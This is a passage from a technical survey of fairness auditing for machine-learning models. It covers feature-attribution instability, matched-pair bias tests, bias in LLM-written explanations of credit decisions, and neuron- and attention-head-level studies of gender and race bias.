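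Breaking the correlations also creates a problem, because it means running the model on people who could not exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. The network's training data contains no such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet these outputs still enter the average.

Correlated features also make explanations unstable when a lender retrains its model. If ZIP code and income bracket carry nearly the same information, chance in training can determine which one the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if a proxy and an ordinary feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy about half the time. An audit of a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, may reach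 the opposite conclusion. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

This result concerns the average importance of a feature over many predictions, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP describes each individual model correctly. The coin flip therefore undermines claims about how a lender builds its models more than claims about the deployed model, which rejected the applicant. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie where two features cannot be separated. It is less clear how different two features must be to avoid the problem, because their simulations give different results. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.3, rankings flip 40% of the time in one simulation and never in another. Attributions also depend on the type of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines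 Explanation* (2026), tree-based and linear models with equivalent predictions had different feature attributions even when trained on the same data.

An attribution score can thus show that postcode lowered this applicant's score. To call postcode a stand-in for the group, the analyst needs evidence from outside the explanation about who lives there and whether postcode predicts repayment for a legitimate reason. The analyst can also miss discrimination, as with the German résumés, where no single word would have a high enough attribution score to attract suspicion.

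### Whether the case is typical

Explaining only one rejection is a more serious limitation for some claims of discrimination than for others. A single pair of similar people who receive clearly different treatment is enough to prove a violation of individual fairness. But showing that a model disadvantages a group requires many cases, and the case that prompted the complaint is unlikely to have been selected at random.

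Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, measured how much violations of individual fairness vary in severity. They take one person's ordinary features, such as education and occupation, and run a network with every combination of protected attributes. Then they sort the resulting probabilities into bands of equal width and count the occupied bands. In symbols, the network is k-discriminant at x if

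C(F(x, z₁), …, F(x, z_K)) = k

where x stands for the ordinary features, z₁ to z_K are the K combinations of protected attributes, F is the network's output and C counts the bands. With bands 0.05 wide, outputs of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.62 occupy two of them. A value of 1 means that the protected attributes make no noticeable difference to this person, and a value of 2 is already a violation of individual fairness.

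Their tool, HyFair, first uses a mathematical solver, which either finds a violating pair or proves that none exists. A randomised search then starts from each pair and looks for similar people with a higher k. On a network trained to predict income from census data, with 90 combinations of protected attributes, the tool found 2,245 violations. The highest k was 19, and on average fewer than four of the violations (about 0.2%) reached it.

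An explanation of one of those extreme cases would poorly represent the rest. The 2,245 cases are also a poor guide to how often real applicants are treated this way, because the search constructs people in order to find violations. However, Akash and colleagues used decision trees to describe the kinds of people for whom the network was most sensitive to protected attributes. When they used the trees' rules to correct the network, the number of violations fell to about 770.

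An analyst who has group records can also average the explanations within each group. In the loan population, postcode contributes −0.3 on average for group B and +0.3 for group A. The difference of 0.6 equals the gap in average scores, so the postcode contributions account for the whole disparity here. However, averages can hide opposite effects within a group, as the earlier example with two age groups showed.

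### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test changes only the protected attribute and repeats the comparison many times, which avoids relying on a single, possibly unrepresentative case. In an early large example, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system scored short texts from 0 to 1 for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for overall positivity.

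The researchers wrote eleven sentence templates, such as "The conversation with <person> was <emotional situation word>". They filled the gaps with emotion words like "heartbreaking", phrases like "my mom" and "my dad", and first names common among African Americans or European Americans. This produced 8,640 sentences. Seven templates took 20 emotion words each and four took none, which makes 144 combinations of template and emotion word. For race, they compared the average rating over 20 African American names with the average over 20 European American names in each combination. For gender, they made eleven comparisons per combination, or 1,584 in total.

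For each system, they then tested whether the average difference was zero. If d(i) is the difference in the i-th of n pairs, the test statistic is

t = mean(d) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. To allow for 438 tests (219 systems, each tested for gender and race), they required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

The results for race were:

| Rating | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
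|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positivity | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the 219 systems, 186 showed a significant difference by race and 167 by gender. Most gave women higher ratings for joy and positivity, and half gave men higher ratings for fear. The differences were small, at most 0.03 on average in systems with a significant bias, though changing a single word could move a rating by as much as 0.34. A simple system that the researchers trained only on the words of the competition's tweets also showed a slight bias, so some of the bias probably came from that data.

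Averaging over pairs addresses the concern that a single case may not be typical, because the peculiarities of individual sentences tend to cancel out. Suppose the differences for race have a standard deviation of 0.02. A difference of 0.01 in one sentence could easily be chance. Over 144 pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.02/√144, or about 0.0017, so an average difference of 0.01 is six times the standard error. The test also doesn't require attribution, because it compares the system's outputs directly and the researchers chose the names for their association with race.

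All 144 comparisons reuse the same 40 names and eleven templates, so the result is firm for these sentences but less so for names and texts in general. Du and colleagues take the results as a violation of demographic parity, but the test compared altered sentences rather than the rates at which real groups receive favourable decisions, which makes it closer to a test of individual fairness. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers still frequently use the sentences to examine sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

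### Equal outputs from opposite contributions

Attribution can also reveal what a comparison of outputs misses. Suppose group B's average income rises by 0.3 while group A's stays the same. Group B's average score is now 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, the same as group A's. If the spread of incomes is unchanged, the lender approves about 46% of each group and satisfies demographic parity.

The penalty for postcode 1 has not changed. On average, income now contributes 0.6 points more for group B than for group A, and postcode contributes 0.6 points less, so the differences cancel. Other measures may still detect the penalty. If everyone with an income above zero counts as qualified, the lender approves about 92% of qualified applicants from group A and 74% from group B, so it fails equality of opportunity, but that test requires knowing who is qualified.

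Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, study this effect in networks that classify medical images. Each neuron that feeds the last layer contributes its weight times its activation to the output. For patients with the same true diagnosis, let Δ(k) be the amount by which a group's average contribution from neuron k differs from the average over all patients. The gap in the output is then the sum of these differences, with their signs. The researchers define a cancellation ratio:

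C = 1 − |Σ Δ(k)| / Σ |Δ(k)|

The ratio is 0 if all differences are in the same direction and 1 if they cancel completely. For income and postcode, without separating applicants by outcome, the ratio is 0 in the original loan population and 1 after group B's income rises.

The team trained 960 networks to recognise malignant skin lesions, with gender as the protected attribute, or to detect glaucoma, with race as the protected attribute. They compared three existing training methods that penalise unequal outputs with versions of those methods that also penalise unequal contributions. Among the fairest networks of acceptable accuracy, those trained only for equal outputs had cancellation ratios between 0.63 and 0.83, so much of the difference between groups did not show in the output. With the added penalty, the ratios fell to between 0.29 and 0.46. The remaining violation of equalised odds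 also shrank by 9% to 39%, while balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

These percentages are optimistic because the team selected the networks by their results on the test data. In a comparison without such selection, a combined measure of accuracy and fairness improved by 1.5% to 10.6%. The cancellation ratio is harder to interpret because, unlike income or postcode, the neurons in these networks have no predefined meaning. Rotating the layer's coordinates and adjusting the final weights to match leaves every output unchanged, but it can reduce the ratio to zero by making a single neuron carry the whole output. A high ratio therefore shows that groups differ along the network's own neurons, but these differences need not correspond to different medical reasons.

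### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Even if a model is fair, its explanations may be more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a network's score rises evenly with income in postcode 0, but in postcode 1 it stays flat up to an income of 0.5 and rises steeply after that. LIME fits a straight line around each applicant. The line is accurate in postcode 0. For someone in postcode 1 with an income of 0.5, it averages the flat and steep parts, so it overstates how much a lower income would reduce her score and understates how much a higher one would raise it. Most members of group B would live in postcode 1, where the explanations are less accurate. Popoola and Sheppard state that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, a finding they credit to a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues.

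Comparing explanations between groups can also help show why a model is less accurate for one of them. Du and colleagues describe a study that used class activation maps to examine a network that analyses faces. Such a map adds up the channels of a late layer, each multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, to highlight the regions that supported the prediction. The network relied on the area around the eyes for people with lighter skin, and on the nose and chin for people with darker skin. Du and colleagues think the network may have fitted the majority in a way that made it less accurate for the minority.

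The maps are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Different regions might be equally informative for different faces, or lighting might differ between the two sets of photographs. As with the three age predictions, the maps also do not show which concepts the network used, and people tend to misread such maps. A stronger test would cover the eyes, nose or chin and measure how much accuracy falls in each group, or retrain the network with more images of darker skin and see whether the maps and error rates become more similar across the groups.

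Many applicants never see attribution scores, because companies increasingly use language models to turn them into prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether the prose is equally good for everyone. They trained models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, leaving out the protected attributes, and selected 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then wrote explanations of these decisions, given each person's features and the three largest SHAP values. One version of the prompt included the person's protected attributes, another omitted them, and a third swapped one of them. Comparing the versions allowed the researchers to separate the effect of a label such as "female" from the effect of the other features.

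The language models often made plausible but false statements, such as presenting a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. They correctly described whether a feature helped or hurt the person for between 71% (GPT-4o mini) and 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of features. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini described the effect of the most important feature correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Younger employees also received more false statements than older ones. Relabelling them as older made practically no difference, so their other features caused the gap.

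Other differences came from the race or gender label itself. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a statement that race and gender had played no role in 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, and these disclaimers took up space. The explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it did not. GPT-4.1 described boys' school results less positively than girls', and when girls were relabelled as boys, its descriptions of their results became as low in positivity as those for boys.

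These problems have different remedies. A better language model can solve the problem of false statements, since Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant group differences in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. It does not solve the problem of labels, because the disclaimers came from one of the most accurate models. Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the group differences in labels, but not the false statements, which followed from features such as work experience. In all of these cases, the language models were explaining decisions already made by someone else, unlike a language model whose stated reasoning omits the role of race in its own hiring or clinical decisions. An audit of the lender's model alone would therefore find none of these differences, although the written explanation may be a rejected applicant's only basis for an appeal.

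## Whether a single neuron can stand for gender or race

If gender and race are not among a network's inputs, feature attribution cannot assign importance to them, but an analyst can look for neurons that represent them. The simplest case would be a neuron that is active for women and inactive for men. The analyst could then use it to tell which gender the network has inferred for an applicant, and switch it off to see whether the decision changes.

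The claim that a single neuron can stand for gender or race has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the neuron detects that concept and nothing else. To support this, a researcher must show that the neuron is active for nearly all examples of the concept and inactive for nearly everything else, including features that often accompany the concept. A neuron that responds to long hair would separate many photographs of women from photographs of men without detecting gender. The channel for written characters that Achtibat and colleagues found does not meet this standard, because it also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers.

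The weak form is that a few neurons account for most of the concept's effect on the output. Ablation tests this by removing a neuron's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. Ablating the chosen neurons should change the biased output a great deal, while ablating the same number of random neurons should not. If the chosen neurons are specific to bias rather than generally important, the network should also keep its other abilities. Neither form implies the other, since a network's output may not depend on a neuron that detects gender perfectly, and a neuron with a large effect on biased outputs may have many other functions.

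### How a neuron gets a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of neurons in image networks. Their method needs a large set of images with marked regions for each concept. It takes a neuron's activation map for every image and keeps only the positions where the activation exceeds a high threshold. Then it measures how well these positions overlap with the regions for a concept:

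IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k) ∩ L(c)| / Σ |M(k) ∪ L(c)|

Here M(k) is the set of pixels where neuron k exceeds its threshold, L(c) is the set of pixels marked with concept c, and the sums run over all images. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold on 200 pixels, the marked cars cover 250 pixels, and 150 pixels belong to both. The union has 300 pixels, so the overlap is 150/300 = 0.5. The neuron takes the label of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is large enough.

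The score penalises both missed regions and false alarms, but a label is still weak evidence that a neuron stands for a concept. "Car" can be a neuron's best match even if much of its activity falls on other things, and the threshold excludes its weaker responses. The labels cover objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, but not gender or race, neither of which occupies a region of a photograph as a car does.

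Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons match concepts better than other axes do. A layer's neurons are only one possible set of axes for describing its activations. Rotating the axes at random turns each new axis into a weighted combination of many neurons, without losing any information. The new axes matched concepts less well than the neurons did, though they would have matched equally well if the network spread its concepts evenly over all directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the follow-up paper, concludes that neurons are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

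This result shows that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but random directions are a weak baseline. It does not show that a neuron matches a concept better than a direction fitted to examples of that concept, as in the later method Net2Vec.

Researchers often label a neuron in a language model by the words it promotes. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. Multiplying that vector by the matrix that turns the final state into word scores shows which words the neuron raises and lowers. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) applies this technique, known as the logit lens, to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One neuron in Olmo-7B most strongly raises words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" and lowers "she", "her" and "woman". Another raises "she" and "her" and lowers "he" and "his". A third raises male first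 names and lowers female ones.

These neurons may not detect gender, because the criterion for selecting them is lenient. Veloso and Schütze count a neuron as interpretable if at least one gender-related word is among the ten it raises most or the ten it lowers most. One neuron on their list raises "him", "them" and "her" and lowers "he" and "she", so it separates object pronouns from subject pronouns rather than male from female.

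### Measuring a neuron's effect

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), by Jesse Vig and colleagues, introduced an early way to measure how much a neuron contributes to biased outputs, which a label based on words or image regions does not show. The method comes from research on causes and effects, such as how a drug changes a patient's health. In a network, the neuron is the mediator between the input and the output.

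For example, suppose a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" more often than "he". A researcher replaces "nurse" with "man" and records the neuron's activation. She then restores the original sentence but holds the neuron at the recorded value. In its simplest form, the indirect effect is

IE = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

where x is the original sentence, x′ is the altered one, z is the neuron's activation and y measures the bias, for instance the probability of "she" minus that of "he". If y is normally 0.4 and falls to 0.3, the indirect effect is −0.1. If changing the whole sentence lowers y by 0.8, this neuron alone can produce an eighth of the change.

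Vig and colleagues applied the method to neurons and to attention heads, which move information between words. They found that some of these components worked fairly independently and captured complementary aspects of gender bias. This suggested that several components contribute to the bias, rather than a single gender neuron.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, measured how strongly neurons react to a protected attribute. They took pairs of inputs that differ only in that attribute and averaged the absolute change in each neuron's activation:

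z(k) = (1/N) × Σ |f(k, x) − f(k, x′)|

where f(k, x) is the activation of neuron k on input x and N is the number of pairs. Neurons above a threshold in the most reactive layer count as biased. Zheng and colleagues report that zeroing the neurons that reacted strongly in pair after pair reduced discrimination.

In the worked example on census data, 21 of the 64 neurons in a layer (32.8%) exceeded the threshold, which is more than a few. The protected attribute was also an input to this network, so some neurons had to react to it if the output did.

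Zheng and colleagues used the biased neurons to search for pairs of similar people whom the network treats differently. For gender in the census data, they found 122,370 pairs, compared with 57,386 for the best earlier method, which uses only the network's output. They then retrained the network on a tenth of each method's pairs, with nearly the same result for both. The rate of discrimination among random inputs fell from 2.88% to 0.19% with their pairs and to 0.21% with the earlier method's.

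### Bias neurons in language models

A neuron can react strongly to gender without making the output more stereotyped. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024), by Yan Liu and colleagues, addresses this with integrated gap gradients, a variant of the integrated gradients method. It attributes the gap between a stereotyped answer and its alternative to individual neurons:

IG²(w) = w × (1/m) × Σ ∂[P(d₁ | kw/m) − P(d₂ | kw/m)] / ∂w

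Here w is the neuron's normal activation, d₁ is the stereotyped answer and d₂ is the alternative. The sum runs over k from 1 to m, raising the activation from near zero to its normal value. For a prompt such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", d₁ is "Women" and d₂ is "Men". A neuron scores high if it widens the gap between the two answers. The team's remedy, bias neuron suppression, sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

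Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the method to newer models, four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino) and seven attributes, including gender, religion and nationality. They zeroed 500 neurons in each model, about 0.1% of the total. To measure bias, they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. In one question, a straight man and a gay man are both at the doctor's, and the model has to say which of them has AIDS. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

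s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and gives the stereotyped answer in three quarters of the other cases scores 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.3. The researchers averaged the score over each model's 150 strongest stereotypes and also tested the models' general knowledge.

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
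|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The Llama result is the best evidence for the weak claim. Llama's bias score fell by 85% using the neurons selected here, but by only 20% using neurons that another method selected by how often they were active for biased sentences.

However, Llama also lost ten points of general accuracy. A model that picks among the three options at random would have a bias score of zero, because it would choose the stereotyped person as often as the other. Llama's score in Filipino fell from 0.34 to 0.00, which could mean that it became less biased or that it became worse at answering the questions. The smaller improvement in Olmo is easier to trust because its general accuracy barely changed.

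The same experiments count against the strong claim. Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons for each attribute separately and compared the sets. Llama's gender set overlapped with each other attribute's set by 34.5% on average, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.1%. Across the three models, the overlap between two attributes ranged from 11% to 81%. Many "gender neurons" are therefore also "nationality neurons" or "religion neurons". The sets for different languages overlapped by only 7% to 31%, so most neurons found with English stereotypes were not found with Filipino ones.

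### Removing neurons that react to an attribute

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tested how much a model's bias depends on very few neurons. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job", and ranked neurons by the absolute difference in activation between the two prompts. They removed between 1 and 40 neurons from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, 40 neurons are 0.03% of the total.

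Removing neurons hardly reduced general ability, with Llama-3.2-1B retaining 99.5% of its performance on average. On ambiguous questions about religion, removing five neurons lowered the model's bias score from 5.3% to 3.7%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.7%. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, removing 20 neurons lowered the score from 6.0% to 1.5%. On questions with a known answer, the same removal changed the score from 3.8% to −1.7%, a slight bias against the stereotype.

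Generated text varied in the same way. In one story, a police officer approaching a Black man at night originally threatened to shoot him, but demanded to search him after five race neurons were removed. Removing the same neurons made another story more hostile, with neighbours now hating a Latino family.

Martra and colleagues attribute this to their ranking's use of absolute values. Suppose one neuron adds 2 points to the stereotyped answer when the prompt mentions a Muslim, and another subtracts 1.5. Both react strongly, so both rank high. Removing both lowers the bias by just 0.5 points, and removing only the second raises it by 1.5. Integrated gap gradients avoid this problem because they keep the sign.

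Chance could also explain the smaller changes. BBQ has 1,200 English questions about religion, half of them ambiguous. The fall from 5.3% to 3.7% is equivalent to five answers out of 600 switching from the stereotyped person to the other one. The fall in the larger model is equivalent to about 14 answers switching this way.

The study also includes a direct test of a single neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. This neuron reacted to religion 32% more strongly than any other, so it was the most likely one to stand for religion in this model. Removing it lowered the religion score from 5.3% to 5.0%, the equivalent of one answer, and left the text unchanged for five of nine test prompts.

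The evidence for gender is thinner. Gender produced the weakest reactions of the five attributes, and the researchers removed gender neurons from only one model, Salamandra-2B, which was trained heavily in Spanish.

### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

The strong claim requires a neuron to respond to one concept and not to others. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, made this requirement part of their selection. They recorded activations for thousands of feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences. For each neuron, they compared one category with the other two in three ways, of which the main one is the standardised difference

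d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the activation for the category in question, and μ₂ and σ₂² are those for the other two together. The other two comparisons cover how often the neuron is active and how large the difference is relative to its usual activation. A neuron qualified only if it clearly preferred a single category.

To test the neurons, You and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to rewrite sentences in a target gender, with the neurons for the other two categories switched off. If the neurons control gendered wording, the share of words in the target gender should rise or stay the same, and the other shares should fall. This mostly happened for feminine and masculine targets, but all the changes were below one percentage point, the largest being a 0.89-point rise in feminine words in Llama. For neutral targets, the share of neutral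 words rose in only one of four tests.

Human raters saw a larger difference, judging that the rewritten sentence had the target gender in 85% to 87% of cases without the intervention and 94% to 99% with it. One of the two raters also thought the meaning changed more often with the intervention.

The small shifts in wording depend on the cut-offs used to select neurons. With the standard cut-off of 0.5 for d, the share of feminine words in one test rose by 0.07 points, but with a cut-off of 0.7 it fell by 0.01. The neurons may also respond to words like "she" and "actress" rather than to gender itself, because every sentence in the larger dataset contains a pronoun that marks its category. A neuron that responds only to the word "she" would do little to help an analyst who suspects that a network infers gender from hobbies on a résumé.

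### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

Most tests of bias neurons measure whether stereotyped answers become less likely. Veloso and Schütze added a test of whether the model still gets ordinary facts about gender right. Continuing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype, while the same continuation is correct for "The sister is nice, isn't".

Integrated gradients were used to find the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, and 50 of these neurons were set to zero. The table gives the average probabilities of the expected answer, the answer with the opposite gender, and a neutral answer such as "they" or "person".

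| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereotyped prompts:** expected answer | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| **Factual prompts:** expected answer | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Neutral | 1.3% | 7.8% |

On the stereotyped prompts, the intervention moved the model from stereotypes to neutral words. But it also made the model less certain that a sister is female, which the stereotyped prompts alone would not show. The model preferred the right answer for every factual prompt before the intervention, and for about 90% of them afterwards.

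Zeroing 50 random neurons changed almost nothing, so the chosen neurons have a special role in gendered predictions. This supports the weak claim. But some of the chosen neurons also serve factual predictions. When Veloso and Schütze kept those and removed only the rest, the probability of the stereotyped answer stayed at 68%. The stereotypes came from the neurons that served both tasks.

A gentler form of ablation replaces each activation with its average instead of zero. In Llama, this reduced both effects by about the same proportion, with the stereotyped answer losing 6.1 points and the factual answer 3.3. The trade-off was worse in Olmo, where the stereotyped answer lost 13.9 points and the factual answer lost 32.5.

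The chosen neurons also affect grammar. Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five in Olmo and counted the kinds of words among its ten most likely continuations. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while verbs rose from 232 to 344. A neuron that helps the model produce any pronoun is not necessarily a gender neuron, even though removing it will make "she" less likely after "nurse".

Both models are fairly small, and the prompts are short English sentences covering two genders. Larger models might separate stereotypes from facts more cleanly. The study still exposes a weakness in earlier evidence, because the same loss of knowledge would look like an improvement on a benchmark that contains only stereotypes.

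### Attention heads in an image model

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, looked for bias in attention heads, which are larger units than single neurons. CLIP represents images and texts in the same vector space, so it can classify a photograph by finding the description that matches it best. Its image network has 384 attention heads, which move information between patches of the image. Each head outputs a vector, so the output of a head that carries information about gender combines many numbers.

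The researchers tested CLIP on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP mistook 78% of female doctors for nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. To find the attention heads responsible, they compared each head's average output for an occupation with the vectors for descriptions such as "doctor" and "woman". They then replaced the output of each of four suspected heads with that head's average output over all images.

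Cramér's V measured bias on a scale from 0, if predictions are independent of gender, to 1, if they are as closely associated with it as possible. Averaged over the occupations with significant gender bias, V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

The overall effect was small, but ablating a single head in the last layer lowered V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237 and raised the share of female doctors whom CLIP classified correctly from 13% to 26%. Ablating all four heads raised the share to 30%.

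Part of the improvement came with more errors on nurses. Ablating the heads raised accuracy by 7.6 points for doctors but lowered it by 5.4 points for nurses, because CLIP now mistook more nurses for doctors. The heads had supplied gender information that helped CLIP recognize nurses but made it worse at recognizing doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore regard ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

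Age did not follow the same pattern. Ablating the three heads the method selected for age lowered the overall V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among security guards, the occupation with the most age bias, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247. CLIP may encode age across more heads, or the method may be worse at finding those heads. The head that dominated the results for doctors was also among the three selected for age, so it is not specific to gender.

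The overall reduction is probably overstated. The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds for selecting heads and kept the pair that lowered V most without reducing accuracy, using the same photographs on which they report the result. The random heads were not selected this way. This matters less for the doctors, where a single head produced most of a much larger change.

### Which form of the claim survives

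The experiments do not support the strong claim that a single neuron stands for gender or race alone. Wherever researchers checked a supposed gender neuron for other functions, they found some, such as handling factual gender, grammar or other protected attributes. The neurons that You and colleagues selected for their exclusivity barely changed the wording.

In some models, a small set of neurons or attention heads has a large effect on a particular biased output. The set depends on the model, the language and the test, and even within one model it depends on the selection method. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gamboa and colleagues found most bias neurons in the last two layers, while You and colleagues found almost half of their gender neurons in the first six. Both findings can be right, because neurons that react to gendered words need not be those that determine the answer. An analyst who refers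 to a model's "gender neurons" therefore needs to say how she found them.

The evidence for race is even weaker, since most of these studies focus on gender. Failing to find a single neuron for race also doesn't show that a network lacks information about it. In the chest X-ray networks, the cues to race were spread across the whole image, and the resulting information could be spread across many neurons too. An analyst who checks neurons one at a time might find none that stands out, even if a weighted sum of their activations would identify race almost perfectly.

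## Why protected concepts are sought in combinations of neurons

Researchers have four main arguments for studying weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons. Protected concepts depend on many simpler cues, a layer has fewer neurons than there are concepts to represent, combinations identify concepts better in tests, and networks may store concepts in directions that overlap. The arguments support different conclusions, and some apply less well to gender and race than to other concepts.

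### Many cues for one concept

Du and colleagues assume that a single neuron captures a simple concept and that several neurons together can represent a more abstract one. They add that protected concepts usually depend on several simpler ones. For instance, local clues such as eye colour and hair colour can indicate race. They conclude that combinations of neurons are more relevant to fairness than single neurons.

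A small calculation shows how weak cues add up. Suppose that each of sixteen neurons responds to a different cue, and that its average activation is half a standard deviation higher in group B than in group A. Activations follow a normal distribution within each group, and the neurons vary independently of one another. The AUC for telling the two groups apart is

one neuron: Φ(0.5 / √2) = 0.64

sum of sixteen neurons: Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92

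where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Adding the neurons multiplies the gap between the groups by 16, from 0.5 to 8, but multiplies the standard deviation only by √16, from 1 to 4. The sums are therefore two standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between the groups, one neuron classifies 60% of people correctly and the sum 84%.

The gain depends on the neurons being independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard deviation of the sum would be 8 instead of 4. The groups would then be only one standard deviation apart, with an AUC of 0.76.

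The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Du and colleagues' argument. A single neuron in the next layer can add the sixteen with equal positive weights and so reach an AUC of 0.92 by itself. A network trained to classify gender has to do something like this, because its output is a single number. A concept that depends on many cues thus needs many neurons in the layers that detect the cues, but a later layer could represent it with one.

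Some language models do seem to have individual neurons that indicate a protected concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a fixed number of neurons. Using probes limited to one neuron, they found neurons that indicated the gender of a person named in the text. They recorded activations only at the surname, to reduce the influence of the first name. However, ablating single neurons of this kind hardly changed the models' ability to classify people by gender. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer had already computed the gender, or that other neurons carried the same information.

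Composition is a better reason to study several neurons when the concept combines attributes. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a model has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Together, the three neurons identify living female soccer players well, though each does so poorly on its own. An analyst looking for discrimination against Black women could face the same situation if the network represents race and gender separately.

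### More concepts than neurons

Even if a later neuron could add up the cues for each concept, there might not be enough neurons for every concept to have its own. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene. If so, at least some concepts must share filters. AlexNet, the image classifier they mainly studied, has 256 filters in its last convolutional layer. They tested it on 1,189 concepts, so 933 would have no filter if each filter represented only one concept.

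However, the researchers chose that list of concepts, and AlexNet may not need all of them to recognise objects. The largest language model that Gurnee and colleagues examined has 524,288 neurons, but it may have to represent more things than that. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 2.5 billion pairs, and many common pairs, such as "social security", have a meaning of their own.

A shortage of neurons also does not determine which concepts must share them. A network could have a neuron only for gender while thousands of rarer concepts share the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found apparently dedicated neurons for broad properties of a text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron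 raised the error by only 0.2%. They suspect that properties like these are important enough to be represented by dedicated neurons, which avoids interference from other concepts. Gender is also relevant to a great deal of text, so the shortage alone gives little reason to expect it to share neurons.

### What Net2Vec measured

Net2Vec replaces such reasoning with a direct comparison between the best single filter and the best combination of filters. Fong and Vedaldi used more than 60,000 images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They tested the filters on classification, which meant detecting whether a concept was present anywhere in an image, and on segmentation, which meant marking the pixels it covered. Segmentation was possible for only 682 concepts because scenes and textures had no pixel labels.

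For segmentation, they combined the filters with the formula

M(x) = σ( Σ w(k) × 1[A(k, x) > T(k)] )

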